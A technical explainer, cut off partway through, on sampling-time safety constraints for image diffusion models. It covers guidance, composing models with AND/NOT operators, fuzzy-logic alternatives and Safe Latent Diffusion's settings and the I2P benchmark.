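# Making diffusion models safer at sampling time by combining models and guidance

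## How diffusion models generate, and where a safety constraint can act

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Diffusion models are the leading method for making images from a written prompt, and developers also use them for audio, video, protein design and text. Safety researchers often test their methods on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download.

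Image diffusion models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures from the web, which include sexual, violent, private and copyrighted material. The models can then produce similar material, sometimes when the user didn't ask for it. One way to prevent this is to leave the model's weights as they are and change the sampling procedure, the code that turns noise into a finished image. This is called a sampling-time constraint. Sampling takes many steps, and at each step the code can combine the model's prediction with that of another model, another prompt or a safety test. Researchers call this composition.

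### Adding noise and taking it away

Most later work builds on a recipe from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean image x₀, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and a second list ε of the same length, filled with random draws from a bell curve. The noisy image at timestep t is a weighted sum of the two:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

The weights αₜ and σₜ follow a fixed schedule, and their squares add up to one. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps. The image is almost intact at timestep 1 and almost entirely gone by timestep 1,000, so the timestep indicates how much noise the image contains.

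During training, the program picks an image, a timestep and some noise at random, combines them using the formula, and gives the network the result along with the timestep. The network predicts the noise, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler starts with pure noise at timestep 1,000, subtracts a small multiple of the network's noise prediction, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats the process from timestep 999 down. The final image should be new, though these models sometimes reproduce training pictures.

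The "early" steps of generation are the noisiest and have the highest timestep numbers. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as a coarse-to-fine process, with overall structure forming before detail. This makes a safety constraint hard to time. Early on, the image is too noisy for a safety test to recognise much in it. By the time the test has more to work with, much of the picture's layout is already settled.

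### Noise, denoiser and score

Some papers on safe sampling correct the predicted noise, while others correct the "denoiser" or the "score", but all three express the same information in different units.

The denoiser is the model's estimate of the clean sample, given the noisy one. It comes from solving the mixing formula for x₀, with the network's prediction ε̂ in place of the true noise:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε̂) / αₜ

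Strictly, this estimate is an average of all the clean images that could have led to xₜ, weighted by how probable each one is given xₜ. In the early steps, many images could have led to xₜ, so the estimate is blurry.

The score is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy sample. It gives the direction in which changing each number in the image would make the whole image more probable, and the sampler uses it to choose which way to move. The score equals −ε̂/σₜ. The sign is negative because adding noise moved the image away from the data, so removing it means moving in the opposite direction.

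Suppose αₜ is 0.8 and σₜ is 0.6, one number in the noisy image is 1.0, and the network predicts that the noise in it is 0.5. The denoiser's value is then (1.0 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.875, and the score is −0.5/0.6, or about −0.83. The conversion uses only known values, so any one of the three quantities gives the other two. Lai and colleagues prove this for the best possible predictions and add a fourth interchangeable form, the velocity. Two methods that look different may therefore be making the same correction. Their strength settings are harder to compare, because a correction of fixed size to the denoiser changes the score by αₜ/σₜ² times as much, and that factor grows as the noise shrinks.

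Text needs a different kind of noise because a number can't be added to a word. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola et al., 2026) describes the two usual methods, which are masking words and replacing them with random ones. The network then learns to restore the originals. Open-weight models of both kinds now exist, with up to 100 billion parameters. The guidance technique described next also applies to them, with the log-probabilities of words replacing scores.

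### Classifier-free guidance

A text-to-image model can make its prediction with a prompt or without one. Nearly all of the methods for steering such a model exploit the difference between the two predictions. The reason comes from Bayes' rule. Write c for the prompt. Then

p(c | xₜ) = p(xₜ | c) · p(c) / p(xₜ)

Take the logarithm of both sides and then the gradient with respect to the noisy image. The term p(c) does not depend on the image, so it drops out:

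∇ log p(c | xₜ) = ∇ log p(xₜ | c) − ∇ log p(xₜ)

The left side is the direction in which the image becomes more recognisable as a case of c. An earlier method, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance (2021), got this direction from a separate image classifier, which had to learn to read noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, used the right side instead, which needs only the diffusion model's own two scores. They trained one network to supply both by blanking out the label in a fraction of the training examples. During sampling, the code adds the difference between the scores, multiplied by a guidance scale w:

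guided score = ∇ log p(xₜ) + w · [∇ log p(xₜ | c) − ∇ log p(xₜ)]

The noise prediction is the score times −σₜ, so the same formula works on noise predictions directly. Say that for one number in the image the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a scale of 7.5 the sampler uses

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45

A scale of 0 would give 0.2 and ignore the prompt, and a scale of 1 would give 0.5, the plain prediction for that prompt. The value 2.45 lies far outside the range between the two, and the network predicted it under neither condition. (Ho and Salimans count their guidance strength from the prompted prediction, so their number for the same setting would be 6.5.)

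Moderate guidance helps a great deal. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares generated images with real ones as a group; lower is better. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that guidance at a scale of 1.5 lowers the FID of the image model DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to 2.27. Too much guidance does harm. On 64-by-64 images, Ho and Salimans measured an FID of 1.80 with no guidance, 1.55 with very weak guidance and 26.22 at the strongest setting they tried. Over the same range, individual images became clearer examples of their class and easier for a classifier to label, but the collection lost its variety. Large scales can also oversaturate the colours and cause visible artefacts. A safety term pushes further on a sample that guidance is already pushing hard, so there may not be much room for it.

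The derivation also assumes exact scores, whereas a trained network supplies only estimates. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two such estimates is in general not the gradient of any classifier. Bayes' rule therefore motivates the formula but does not guarantee where the samples end up, so a safety method built on the same formula lacks that guarantee too.

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the safety problem in the same terms, treating "safe" as one more condition:

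∇ log p(xₜ | c, safe) = ∇ log p(xₜ | c) + ∇ log p(safe | xₜ, c)

The model already supplies the first term on the right. The second is the direction in which the finished image becomes more likely to be safe, and it is not known exactly. Sampling-time constraints differ largely in how they estimate it. Negative guidance reverses the sign of guidance toward an unwanted concept. Other methods push away from a negation set, which is a collection of examples to avoid, or follow a separate safety classifier.

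### One network or several

"Composition" can mean that the sampler combines predictions from several models, which different people may have trained on different data, or that it runs a single model several times per step under different prompts.

The literature does not always distinguish combining models from guidance. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes its method for adding and subtracting concepts as composing a set of diffusion models, but the published algorithm calls one network, once for each concept and once with no concept. With a single concept, it reduces to classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans mention that guidance could also use two networks, but they chose a shared one because it was simpler and added no parameters.

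Most safety methods also use a single network. Negative guidance compares the network's prediction for the user's prompt with its prediction for a forbidden prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion works in much the same way, steering away from a fixed list of harmful words with adjustable strength.

Both predictions come from the same weights and training data, which matters when someone treats the second as a check on the first. If the network has learned poorly what makes a certain kind of image harmful, its prediction for the harmful concept will be inaccurate in just the cases where the check is needed. Separately trained models could fail on different images, although two models trained on the same web images may well share their faults. Liu and colleagues assume independence between concepts rather than between predictions, meaning that, given the image, whether it fits one description carries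 no information about whether it fits another. That assumption can hold even when every prediction comes from one flawed network.

### Four places to act

A developer can make an image generator safer by changing the training data, the weights, or the sampling loop, or by filtering prompts or finished images. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) and *AEGIS* (2026) both divide safety methods in roughly this way.

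Filtering the training data means removing harmful pictures before the model learns from them. Applying this to an existing model means retraining it, which the first of those papers puts at more than 150,000 hours on A100 processors for Stable Diffusion, and retraining might not fix every problem. The results also depend on what is removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews work largely on language models and finds that removing whole scientific domains can build a durable safeguard, while removing examples of simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. It is unclear whether nudity in an image model is more like a scientific domain or a simpler tendency.

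Concept erasure changes the weights of a finished model so that it no longer produces a given concept. One method, ESD, retrains the model until its output for the concept matches its output with no prompt. *AEGIS* argues for erasure because the model no longer depends on an outside detector, and because adversarial prompts, which people write to get harmful output past a safeguard, have less to evade. Na and colleagues object that erasure takes computation and carefully labelled data, and risks damaging the model's other abilities.

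A constraint in the sampling loop usually needs no retraining, and its operator can quickly change the list of forbidden content. The same is true of a filter, which runs outside the generation process. Stable Diffusion's public code includes a filter that checks finished images.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them with their own sampling code, so the user controls both the filter and the sampling loop. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial for such a user to disable, and a sampling-time constraint looks no harder to remove, since the user can run a sampler that lacks it. Undoing an erasure takes further training, with suitable examples and some computing time. With enough of both, Casper and colleagues write, any safeguard can be undone. Filtering the training data tends to hold up better than erasure. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk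 Management Framework* (2026), models that never learned the hazardous material resist harmful retraining far better than models patched afterwards. Even so, a determined user can train the model on the kind of images that were filtered out.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. If a company instead runs the model on its own servers and users can only send prompts, they can't change the sampling loop or the filter, so an attacker has to find wording that gets past them.

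### Measuring a constraint

The basic safety measure is the unsafe rate, the share of outputs that a safety classifier flags. It is usually called the attack success rate when the prompts are adversarial. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts an image as unsafe when NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, gives it a nudity probability above 0.6. By that standard, Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ordinary guidance produced unsafe images for 96.2% of the 1,000 prompts in one adversarial set. A different detector or threshold would give a different rate, so figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

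Two more figures measure how the constraint affects images generated from ordinary prompts. For FID, Kim and colleagues compared 10,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, with 10,000 images that the model generated from COCO captions. FID compares the two sets only as wholes, so a model could score well while ignoring its prompts. The CLIP score measures how well each image fits its prompt, using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and higher is better. All three figures are computed with neural networks, so those networks' errors affect them.

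These measures help answer three questions about any sampling-time constraint. The first is how often unsafe output still gets through, on ordinary prompts and on adversarial ones, and whether any proof supports the result. The second is how much work it takes someone who holds the weights to remove the constraint. The third is how much the constraint reduces image quality and how much computation it adds. Classifier-free guidance already runs the network twice at every step, and a separate harmful prompt usually adds a third run. Accounting for extra runs can change which method scores better. On 128-by-128 images, Ho and Salimans reached an FID of 2.43 with 256 steps, against 2.97 for a rival that used classifier guidance and about as many steps. When they halved their steps to make the computation equal, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than the rival's.

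## Composable Diffusion: adding and subtracting concepts

A rule such as "draw what the prompt describes, but nothing sexual" looks like arithmetic, where you add the model's prediction for the prompt and subtract its prediction for sexual content. Liu and colleagues published formulas for this in 2022 and called the method Composable Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion uses a similar subtraction. The formulas take only a few lines of code, but it is harder to say which images they should produce, especially for subtraction.

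### Diffusion models as energy functions

Liu and colleagues start from energy-based models, an older family of generative models. In these, a network gives each image x a single number, its energy E(x), and low energy means high probability:

p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Getting true probabilities would require dividing by the total over all possible images, which nobody can compute, but sampling does not need the total. In a procedure called Langevin dynamics, the sampler starts from noise, then repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy and adds a little fresh noise. A diffusion sampler does nearly the same thing, but it uses the network's noise prediction instead of the energy's gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a trained diffusion model as an energy-based model whose energy function is not written explicitly.

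This view is useful because energy-based models are easy to combine. Multiplying two models' probabilities gives a distribution, called a product of experts, that is high only where both are high. The energies are in the exponents, so multiplying the probabilities adds the energies and their gradients. It seems to follow that we can sample from the product of two diffusion models by adding their noise predictions.

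The energy-based argument is incomplete because a network's output need not be the gradient of any energy. Liu and colleagues think this does little harm, because in earlier work networks built to output true gradients performed about as well as ordinary ones.

### The AND and NOT operators

Suppose the image should fit several descriptions c₁ to cₙ at once. If the descriptions are independent given the image, Bayes' rule gives

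p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) · ∏ [p(x | cᵢ) / p(x)]

Each ratio measures how much more probable the image is under one description than in general. In terms of noise predictions, this is the AND operator:

ε̂ = ε(x) + Σ wᵢ · [ε(x | cᵢ) − ε(x)]

Here ε(x) is the prediction without a prompt, and wᵢ sets the strength of each concept.

Negation is less clear. Liu and colleagues point out that the opposite of "dark" could be "bright", but it could also be random noise. They therefore never negate a concept alone. They pair an unwanted concept h with a wanted one c, and divide:

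p(x | c, not h) ∝ p(x) · p(x | c) / p(x | h)

ε̂ = ε(x) + w · [ε(x | c) − ε(x | h)]

This division only approximates "not". If an image has probability q of showing the harm, it has probability 1 − q of not showing it, but the formula uses 1/q instead. For an image that certainly shows the harm, 1 − q is 0, which would rule the image out, whereas 1/q is 1, which only gives it less weight than others. The two formulas also treat harmless images differently. If two images have q of 0.01 and 0.0001, 1 − q weights them almost equally, at 0.99 and 0.9999, while 1/q gives the second a hundred times the weight of the first. So the NOT operator never completely forbids anything, and it keeps pushing images that were already safe.

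### Experiments with blocks and faces

Liu and colleagues trained models on images each labeled with one concept, then asked for up to three concepts at once. The images were either computer-drawn scenes of simple blocks, from the CLEVR dataset, or photographs of faces. For each setting, they generated 5,000 images and used a classifier to count how many showed every requested concept.

| Test | One concept | Two concepts | Three concepts |
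|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks at given positions | 86.4% | 59.2% | 31.4% |
| Spatial relations between blocks | 60.4% | 21.8% | 2.8% |
| Attributes of faces | 99.3% | 92.7% | 68.9% |

The method did well by the standards of the time. The best rival placed three blocks correctly in 7.3% of images. On faces, one rival reached 80.9% with three attributes, but its images were much less realistic, with an FID of 34.6 against the method's 17.0. The method's accuracy still falls quickly with more concepts. If each block independently had an 86.4% chance of being right, all three would be right about 65% of the time, twice the measured rate.

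We can learn little about negation from these experiments. The block tests used only AND, since "not at this position" does not describe an image. The face tests used both AND and NOT, but Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy for NOT separately. The face attributes were smiling, glasses and gender, each with two labelled values, so "not male" had a definite opposite in the training data. Most harms have no such opposite, and none of the tests involved harmful content.

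The paper also tries the method on GLIDE, OpenAI's text-to-image model, and describes several failures. When asked for a bear in a red forest, GLIDE drew a red bear. Combining "a dog" AND "the sky" produced a dog-shaped cloud. GLIDE also could not contribute the concept "person" because its developers had trained it to avoid images of people, which would also make NOT less effective at excluding people.

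Liu and colleagues also say in their conclusion that they "found limited success when composing diffusion models trained on different datasets", though they give no figures. Energy-based models had been composed successfully in this way, so they suggest making diffusion networks more like energy-based ones. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use a separately trained model as an independent check.

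Zhang, Murtuza-Lanier and colleagues (2025) later went somewhat further in *Product of Experts for Visual Generation*. They inserted objects into photographs by combining two image models, one that follows a depth map and one that fills in missing regions. But both models belong to the FLUX.1 family, so they may well share faults.

### Why added scores miss the product

The sampler causes part of the problem. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding scores gives the wrong answer even when every network is perfect. At each timestep, the sampler requires the score of the target distribution with noise added. For a product, this means multiplying the clean distributions and then adding noise. But each diffusion model only supplies the score of its own noised distribution, so adding two scores is equivalent to adding noise before multiplying, which gives a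 different result at every noise level except zero.

An example with a single number in place of an image shows the gap. N(m, v) denotes a bell curve with centre m and variance v, and the two models are N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1). The product of two bell curves with equal variance is a bell curve halfway between them with half the variance, here N(0, 0.5). Suppose we now add noise of variance 1.

- Multiplying first gives N(0, 0.5), and the noise raises the variance to 1.5.
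- Adding the noise first gives N(−1, 2) and N(1, 2), whose product is N(0, 1).

The correct score at a point x is therefore −x/1.5, while the added scores give −x, a pull towards the centre that is 50% too strong. The error changes with the noise level and the sampler accumulates it on the way down. Starting from very strong noise, a standard sampler that follows the added scores ends with a variance of about one third instead of one half. (A mixture, which averages the probabilities of models trained on separate data, say, avoids this problem, because noising an average is the same as averaging the noised versions.)

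Du and colleagues measured the effect on a product of two simple shapes in the plane, scoring samples by their average log-likelihood under the correct product, where higher is better. Ordinary sampling scored −6.47, and their repaired sampler scored 2.40. When they trained a model with more timesteps, so that ordinary sampling used as much compute as the repaired sampler, it scored −2.92, so finer steps alone do not solve the problem.

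They show that the same error affects guidance at any scale above 1, so almost every practical use of these formulas has it. In a rule like "this prompt and not that harm", doubling the strength w therefore does not produce the distribution in which the harm counts twice as heavily, and developers have to find a good value by trial and error.

### The repair: extra Monte Carlo steps

The added scores are the exact score of the product of the noised distributions, not of the noised product. As the noise shrinks to zero, the product of the noised distributions also approaches the correct target. The sampler can therefore keep using the added scores, provided it converges to the distribution at each noise level before moving to the next.

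Du and colleagues do this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that make many small random moves whose long-run distribution is the desired one. In the example above, repeated moves at noise variance 1 would settle into N(0, 1), which is not the noised product. This mismatch doesn't affect the final result, because the moves at zero noise settle into the correct distribution, N(0, 0.5). The simplest version is easy to program because the code repeats its usual denoising update several times at one noise level before going to the next.

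A more exact version proposes each move, then accepts or rejects it by comparing the probabilities before and after. This requires the probability itself, up to a constant, but an ordinary diffusion model gives only its gradient. Du and colleagues therefore trained networks that output an energy.

Some of the gains were large. On scenes with five blocks at given positions, accuracy rose from 57.4% with ordinary sampling to 62.3% with the simpler correction and 72.7% with the more exact one. The paper also multiplied a diffusion model by a separate image classifier to produce images of a chosen class. The share of images that a second classifier recognised as that class rose from 18.6% with ordinary sampling to 89.9% with the simpler correction and 94.6% with the more exact one. This result is more encouraging for safety, because a classifier that recognises safe images could be used in the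 same way.

Du and colleagues report that sampling can take five times as long, and an energy network doubles the memory and computation. Typical sampling code clips pixel values to a fixed range at every step, but they had to switch this off because their images otherwise drifted towards uniform textures. Zhang and colleagues add a selection procedure that runs several samples in parallel, scores them with vision-language models during sampling, and replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones.

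Extra steps can't help when the distributions being combined do not overlap, and Du and colleagues' sampler failed on such products. An adversarial prompt may come close to this situation. If nearly every image that fits the prompt is harmful, almost no image satisfies both the prompt and the safety condition, but the sampler still returns an image.

### Why subtraction is riskier

A product of bell curves is always another bell curve. A quotient may not be a distribution at all. Let the model be N(0, 1) and the unwanted concept N(1, 1), and divide the first by the second raised to a power w. For w below 1, the result is

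N(−w/(1 − w), 1/(1 − w))

At w = 0.5 this is N(−1, 2). The mean has moved away from the unwanted concept, as intended, but the variance has doubled. In this example, subtraction halves the share of samples above 1, where the unwanted concept is centred, from 15.9% to 7.9%. It also raises the share below −3 from 0.13% to 7.9%, a nearly sixtyfold increase.

The distribution shifts and widens quickly as w approaches 1, reaching N(−9, 10) at w = 0.9. At w = 1 the squared terms cancel and leave a curve proportional to e^(−x). The area under this curve is infinite, so no valid distribution exists, and a sampler that followed its score would drift toward lower x forever. Du and colleagues used a power of 0.5 in their experiments.

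The order of noising and combining matters here too. With w = 0.5 and noise of variance 1, the true noised quotient has variance 3, but subtracting the scores gives a variance of 4. The resulting distribution is too wide, whereas adding scores in the earlier example made it too narrow. In two-dimensional tests, Du and colleagues found that ordinary sampling failed on negated distributions but their Monte Carlo sampler worked.

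Blohm and Garg (2026), in *Composition of Pretrained Diffusion Models*, compare this plain quotient with the form that comes from classifier-free guidance:

p(x)^(1+γ) / p(x | h)^γ

With the extra power in the numerator, the same two bell curves give N(−γ, 1), which is valid at any strength. But this depends on the unwanted concept being about as spread out as the model's own distribution. If the concept's variance is 0.5 instead of 1, the result stops being valid at γ = 1. A specific harm probably covers a narrower range of images than the model as a whole, which is the unfavourable case. Blohm and Garg conclude that neither form guarantees a valid distribution, though the guidance form behaves much better in practice.

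The numerator of Liu and colleagues' NOT operator includes the wanted concept as well as the general model, so a detailed prompt may keep the result under control where a vague one would not. Real samplers also take a limited number of steps, so an image can't diverge to infinity. It is more likely to be distorted or to drift from its prompt. Anyone who subtracts a harmful concept from a prompt therefore has to choose between a weak setting that leaves much of the harm in place and a strong one that may have no well-defined target.

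### When composition provably works

Adding scores often produces good images despite all this. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, starting with a definition of successful composition. They pair each distribution being combined with a function that extracts the aspect it should contribute, such as an image's style or subject. The combined distribution is a "projective composition" if applying each function to it gives the same result as applying that function to the corresponding original distribution. An oil painting of someone's dog, for example, should match the painting model in style and the dog model in subject. The definition allows images that neither model would produce alone.

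They then prove that adding scores achieves this under a strict condition. The pixels must divide into separate, independent groups, with each model controlling one group and treating all other pixels like a shared background. Each model then, in effect, pastes its object onto the background and leaves the rest unchanged. Noise does not mix the groups, so multiplying the distributions before or after adding noise gives the same result, and the standard sampler is correct without Monte Carlo correction.

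The AND operator uses the model's general distribution as the background, and this choice greatly affects the results. Bradley and colleagues tried it with models trained on single-block scenes, and combining many positions often produced no blocks at all. With an empty scene as the background, the same models could place several. When the training scenes held one to five blocks, the general distribution worked tolerably well, because a randomly cluttered scene looks much the same with one chosen block added. Bradley and colleagues think this explains many of Liu and colleagues' successes.

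A second theorem covers aspects that are not tied to particular pixels. The combined distribution is still correct if some reversible transformation of the image separates the aspects, even when that transformation is unknown. But the theorem does not guarantee that a sampler can reach that distribution. In one experiment, combining yellow objects with blue, cyan or magenta ones worked well, but combining them with red, green, brown or grey ones failed. Du and colleagues' repair, which uses more elaborate samplers with Monte Carlo steps, also failed in those cases.

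The theorems cover only products, with no negated term, so they don't apply to a safety rule of the form "not that harm". Their condition would also be hard for such a rule to meet. Bradley and colleagues found that "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat", but combining it with "photo of a horse" gave a strange result because both prompts determine the subject. A prompt for a person and a ban on nudity both concern the same body, so they seem closer to the dog and horse case. A ban on a logo in the corner of the picture would probably meet the condition more easily.

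*CMAD* (Barbano, Denker and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic objection that there is no reason the images someone wants should follow a product, or any other fixed formula, of the distributions the available models have learned. It proposes stating the goal as a loss function on the finished image and training small corrections that steer several models towards it together. This would suit safety, where the goal is usually a test that the output must pass. However, the method needs training that the simple formulas avoid. So far it has been tried only on handwritten digits, with each model drawing one horizontal stripe.

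### Lists of harms and fuzzy logic

A real safety rule bans more than one concept, and Blohm and Garg show that products of probabilities represent such rules badly. With the usual operators, "the prompt, and not A, and not B" divides the prompt's distribution by p(A) · p(B), where p(A) is the image's probability under concept A. "The prompt, and not both A and B together" gives the same formula. The intended rule, "neither A nor B", should instead divide by p(A) + p(B).

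Multiplying the scores instead of adding them could matter in practice. Suppose one image scores 1 for nudity and 0.01 for gore, and another scores 0.1 for both. Both products are 0.01, so the formula penalises the images equally, because the first image's low gore score offsets its high nudity score. With the sum, the penalties are 1.01 and 0.2, so the first image's penalty is about five times as large. Products also count duplicates, so if a list contains both "nudity" and "naked people", the sampler subtracts nearly the same prediction twice, which unintentionally raises the strength.

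Blohm and Garg replace the operators with ones from fuzzy logic, a form of logic in which statements can be partly true. Their versions, which they name after the mathematician J. Dombi, are

p₁ AND p₂ = p₁p₂ / (p₁^λ + p₂^λ)^(1/λ)

p₁ OR p₂ = (p₁^λ + p₂^λ)^(1/λ)

NOT p = c² / p

The reference distribution c is typically the model without a prompt. As λ grows, the operators follow ordinary logic more closely, with AND approaching the smaller of the two values and OR the larger. The score for AND is a weighted average that gives more weight to the distribution under which the image is less probable. An average of vectors can't be longer than the longest of them, so the combined score never exceeds the largest individual score, whereas adding two identical scores doubles their size.

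AND never exceeds either of its inputs, so in "this prompt and not that harm", the prompt's distribution caps the result even if the negated part has no valid distribution by itself. This prevents the runaway described in the previous section. Harmful images are still possible, because NOT is a reciprocal and leaves some weight on images that plainly show the harm.

The method has its own drawbacks. Its weights depend on probabilities that the code must estimate as it samples, and a high λ can make the weights shift abruptly between models from one step to the next. As with products, the combined scores don't match those of the noised target distribution, and correcting this involves running many samples in parallel and reweighting them.

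Blohm and Garg tested the logic on toy models, each of which stood for one true-or-false statement. For the rule "exactly one of these two statements is true", 97% of their samples satisfied it, compared with none using products and mixtures. For a rule about whether an odd number of ten statements was true, which has over a thousand terms, 89% did. For "exactly one of ten", only 7% did, again compared with none using products and mixtures. This last rule is the closest of the three to a long list of prohibitions, because it consists mostly of clauses of the form "not both of these".

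The advantage nearly disappears on real images. Blohm and Garg gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 ten pairs of prompts, each with something to draw and something to avoid, such as a strawberry without a red colour palette. They subtracted the images' CLIP score for the unwanted prompt from their score for the wanted one, so higher is better. Ordinary negative guidance scored 7.29. The new operators scored 6.91, 7.40 and 7.02 at three strengths, with standard deviations of about 2 to 3, so neither approach is clearly better. None of the ten pairs involved sexual or violent content.

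## Safe Latent Diffusion: steering away from a list of harmful words

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, first released in late 2022, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of subtraction into a safety method for Stable Diffusion. They tested it on thousands of prompts that tend to produce sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing pictures. Most of the results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, now a very old model, so they are mainly of historical interest, though later papers still use the method as a baseline.

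### Three predictions per step

At every step, the sampler runs the network on the same noisy image with no prompt, with the user's prompt c, and with a fixed text h that lists harms. The list has twenty entries, including "hate", "nudity", "blood", "weapons" and "cruelty". Schramowski and colleagues based it on the content policies of services such as OpenAI's DALL·E, and an operator can edit it.

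All twenty entries go into a single prompt, so the sampler needs only one harm prediction however long the list is. This avoids the problem Blohm and Garg describe with multiplying many separate probabilities. But the text encoder, the part of the model that turns words into numbers, then blends the harms together, and some may count for much less than others.

The method extends classifier-free guidance with a safety term γ:

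ε̂ = ε(x) + w · [ε(x | c) − ε(x) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(x | h) − ε(x)]

Here w is the ordinary guidance scale and μ is the safety weight, which the sampler sets separately for each element. An element is one number in the image. (Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, so an element is not a pixel.) The weight depends on how the prompt's prediction compares with the harm prediction:

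- If ε(x | c) − ε(x | h) is below a threshold λ, then μ is s · |ε(x | c) − ε(x | h)|, up to a maximum of 1. The number s is the safety scale.
- Otherwise μ is 0, and the element gets ordinary guidance.

Take the element from the earlier guidance example, where the network predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with one. At a guidance scale of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 2.45. Suppose the harm list gives 0.6. The difference 0.5 − 0.6 is −0.1, which is below the threshold, and a typical s of 1,000 brings the weight to its maximum of 1. The safety term is then 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the sampler uses

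0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4) = −0.55

The correction has more than cancelled the prompt's influence on this element.

When μ is 1, the two no-prompt predictions inside the bracket cancel and leave ε(x) + w · [ε(x | c) − ε(x | h)], which is Liu and colleagues' NOT operator. Safe Latent Diffusion's update to each element therefore falls somewhere between ordinary guidance and NOT. It has the same weaknesses as other subtraction methods, but it subtracts at fewer elements than NOT does.

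Many image generators already offer a simpler alternative, the negative prompt. This method replaces the no-prompt prediction with the harm prediction throughout, which for the same element gives 0.6 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.15. The result is close to that of the full safety weight, and the method needs two network runs per step instead of three. Schramowski and colleagues object that it offers no fine control, changes the image a great deal, and takes away the negative prompt, which users want for their own purposes.

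### A misprint in the formula

The paper prints the safety weight as max(1, |φ|), where φ is s times the difference between the two predictions, which would make 1 the smallest possible weight. In the example, |φ| is 100, so the safety term would be 40 and the sampler would use about −298, ruining the image. But the surrounding text describes a weight capped at 1, so that large values of s set more elements to 1.

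MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the released code to another framework, caps the weight at 1, which matches the paper's text. The correct formula is therefore min(1, |φ|), and implementing the printed version produces a different, broken method.

### What the threshold selects

Schramowski and colleagues call the threshold the most important parameter. They intend it to pick out the elements where the prompt steers towards the harm, so that the rest of the picture stays the same.

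The test does this only roughly, because it depends on the sign of the difference. If we reverse the signs in the worked example, the predictions become −0.2, −0.5 and −0.6. The prompt still pushes the element in the harmful direction by the same amount, but the difference is now +0.1, so with a threshold of 0.01 the sampler makes no correction. Positive and negative values in a latent have no fixed meaning, so there seems to be no reason to treat the two cases differently. A threshold of 1 would catch both, but it would also correct nearly everything else.

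### Warm-up, momentum and the four settings

Safe Latent Diffusion also has a warm-up period, during which the sampler computes the safety term but doesn't apply it. This lets the overall layout form before any correction. Schramowski and colleagues recommend between 5 and 20 warm-up steps out of about 50. A longer warm-up preserves more of the original picture, but harmful content may already be part of the layout when correction begins.

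Momentum is meant to deal with that. The sampler keeps a running average ν of past safety terms and adds a share of it to the current one:

γₜ = μ · [ε(x | h) − ε(x)] + m · νₜ

νₜ₊₁ = β · νₜ + (1 − β) · γₜ

The average builds up during the warm-up, so the first corrections are already strong if the image has been moving steadily towards harmful content. Momentum can also push the correction past the limit that clipping seems to set. If the unmodified safety term stays at 0.4 and m is 0.5, γ rises towards 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, and the element in the example goes to −3.55 instead of −0.55. In the paper's trials, values of m above 0.5 could cause visible artefacts.

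Schramowski and colleagues combined these controls into four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale s | Threshold λ | Momentum share m | Averaging factor β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The safety scale probably matters less than its range suggests, because even at 200, a difference of 0.005 between the predictions is enough to bring the weight to 1. The maximum setting is stronger mostly because its threshold lets nearly every element through and it has no warm-up. At this setting, the method behaves much like a negative prompt, as Schramowski and colleagues observed and as the algebra above implies.

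Safe Latent Diffusion describes how its settings affect particular images. The weak setting removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it may leave nudity in an oil painting. When the original image showed a naked person, the medium setting tended to add something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings added progressively more clothing. The paper argues that an adult artist and a small child need different settings, and for children it recommends also filtering the finished image.

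### The I2P benchmark

To test the method, the researchers built Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a collection of 4,703 prompts that real people had written for Stable Diffusion. Many later papers also use it. In September and October 2022, the researchers searched Lexica, a website of generated images, for 26 words and phrases covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each word or phrase, they kept the prompts behind up to 250 of the top images.

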